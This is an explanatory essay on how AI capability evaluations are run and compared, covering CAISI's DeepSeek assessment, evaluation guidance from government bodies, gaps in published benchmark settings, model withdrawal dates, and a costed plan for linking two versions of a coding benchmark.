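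CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, while by DeepSeek's own results it matched models about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its list beforehand, so it couldn't pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly. But the estimated gap also depends on how fields are weighted. CAISI gave mathematics and hacking equal weight, and DeepSeek came within a few points of the best US models in mathematics but scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% in hacking.

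CAISI's fixed settings also make some of its scores hard to compare with other evaluators' scores. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than theirs, probably because of its prompts, harness and budgets. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out a larger disagreement. CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, but an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. Measuring consistently within each series isn't enough to determine which trend is right.

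In its *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in a comparable way, with the same criteria and graders. But it advises them to standardise prompts and settings only as far as their purpose requires, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model shows little about what the model can do. Nine national governments and the European Union cooperate through the network, whose guidance appeared on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute in July 2026.

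This division is sensible, although the same grader may not be equally accurate on every model. The guidance also excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, and many of the hardest problems arise in these areas.

The guidance advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, so that they don't fit the prompts to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, which would leave about 25 questions of a 100-question test for the final score. If a model got half of those right, the standard error would be 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if the evaluator used all 100. The guidance acknowledges that the size of each set matters more than the percentage.

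Its advice on version numbers has a weakness, which is that the numbers show the type of change but not how much it moved the scores, and readers who follow a trend need to know both. A new design gets a new main number (2.0.0), an addition or adjustment changes the middle number (1.1.0), and a bug fix changes only the last (1.0.1). METR's statistical correction in March 2026 was a bug fix, but it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

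*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), asks evaluators to publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends withholding dangerous material and some of the test questions. Evaluators can then compare scores on the public and private questions to look for leaks. ISED also warns that overly rigid standards could encourage developers to game the tests.

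### What published results leave out

Most published scores don't follow this advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers public results into a common format, and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.

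Every agent test lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developer reported none of the basic settings and the outside evaluator reported 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing details may be in documents that the system didn't process. Others may not apply, since users can no longer set a temperature for some models.

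Independent checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%). They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with results from more than one party, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which cases they count.

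The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval includes the variation from drawing a different set of questions, so two runs on the same questions should differ less, but a gap of more than 5% on a small test can still be noise. With so many settings missing, readers often can't tell whether a gap comes from chance or from the protocol.

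### When companies withdraw old models

Evaluators need old models to run an overlap between protocols, but companies keep most of them available for only a year or two. The table gives the withdrawal dates for the seven models that METR listed under both versions of its time horizon. The dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI's current list, and an earlier copy of that list, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which gives two dates for one version of GPT-4.

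| Model | Withdrawal from its developer's standard service |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |

After January 2027, outsiders won't be able to repeat METR's comparison through these services, although cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its general models but may give only about two weeks for previews. Anthropic lists as one drawback of retiring models that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies".

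Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that researchers can still request access to the model. Anthropic doesn't promise this for other models, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

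Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the files that contain what a model learned in training. It could therefore make an old model available to evaluators for a few weeks a year, which should cost much less than running it all year. It would also need to preserve the software and settings used to run the model, since the same weights can perform differently on another system.

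Open-weight models avoid the problem because evaluators can keep their own copies. But CAISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was eight months behind the leading US models, so a link based only on open-weight models might not hold at the top of the scale.

### A plan for one revision

Suppose an evaluator has a coding test with 100 tasks. Version 2 keeps 60 of them unchanged, drops the other 40 because they are faulty, leaked or too easy, and adds 60 longer tasks. It also moves to a new harness with a larger token budget.

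The evaluator keeps 12 models as anchors, ranging from weak models that still solve a few tasks to the current leaders. Eight are open-weight models, stored with their serving software. The other four are recent commercial models, which should stay available throughout the overlap. Twelve is a compromise, since detecting a 10% stretch in the scale could take about twice as many.

All 12 anchors attempt every task in both versions. Differences in their scores on the 60 shared tasks show the effect of the new harness, because the models and tasks are the same. To separate the effect of the budget, the evaluator also records each model's result at the point where the old limit would have stopped it. This works only if the model doesn't know its budget, since it might otherwise pace itself differently. For six months, the evaluator also runs every newly released model on both versions.

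If a company announces it will withdraw an anchor before version 2 is ready, the evaluator runs that model on whatever new tasks are finished. The evaluator can regrade saved transcripts later, but can't tell from them how the model would have done on a task it never attempted.

The evaluator freezes the wording and scoring of the 60 shared tasks, the grader, the analysis code and a working copy of the old harness. The evaluator tunes the new harness only on separate practice tasks. If the grader has to change too, the old and new graders both score the same saved transcripts.

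The evaluator reports the results as versions 1 and 2, each with its own trend line, and publishes the link between them with its margin of error. Any later correction that noticeably changes scores gets a new version name and a recalculated series, even if it fixes only one line of code.

Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports from AISI's data that one 100-million-token run of Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. At that rate of $0.80 per million tokens, if an average attempt uses 5 million tokens, it costs $4 and takes half an hour. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally made about eight attempts per task. This plan uses three because further attempts at the same task add little information.

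| Extra work | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 anchors on version 1 | 3,600 | $14,400 |
| 12 anchors on version 2 | 4,320 | $17,280 |
| Four new models on version 1 | 1,200 | $4,800 |
| Total | 9,120 | $36,480 |

With 50 attempts running at once, the runs would take about four days, so even 60 days' notice is enough if the new tasks are ready. Timing people on the new tasks could cost more than the overlap. If the tasks take four hours on average and three people attempt each one, the work takes 720 hours, or $72,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The evaluator would have to pay for this work in any revision that adds timed tasks.

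At the same price per token, a week-long task that uses a billion tokens would cost $800 per attempt. Three attempts by each of the 12 anchors would cost $28,800 for that task alone, nearly as much as running the anchors through both versions. Giving such tasks only to the four strongest anchors would cut the cost to $9,600, but the link for the longest tasks would then depend on four models.
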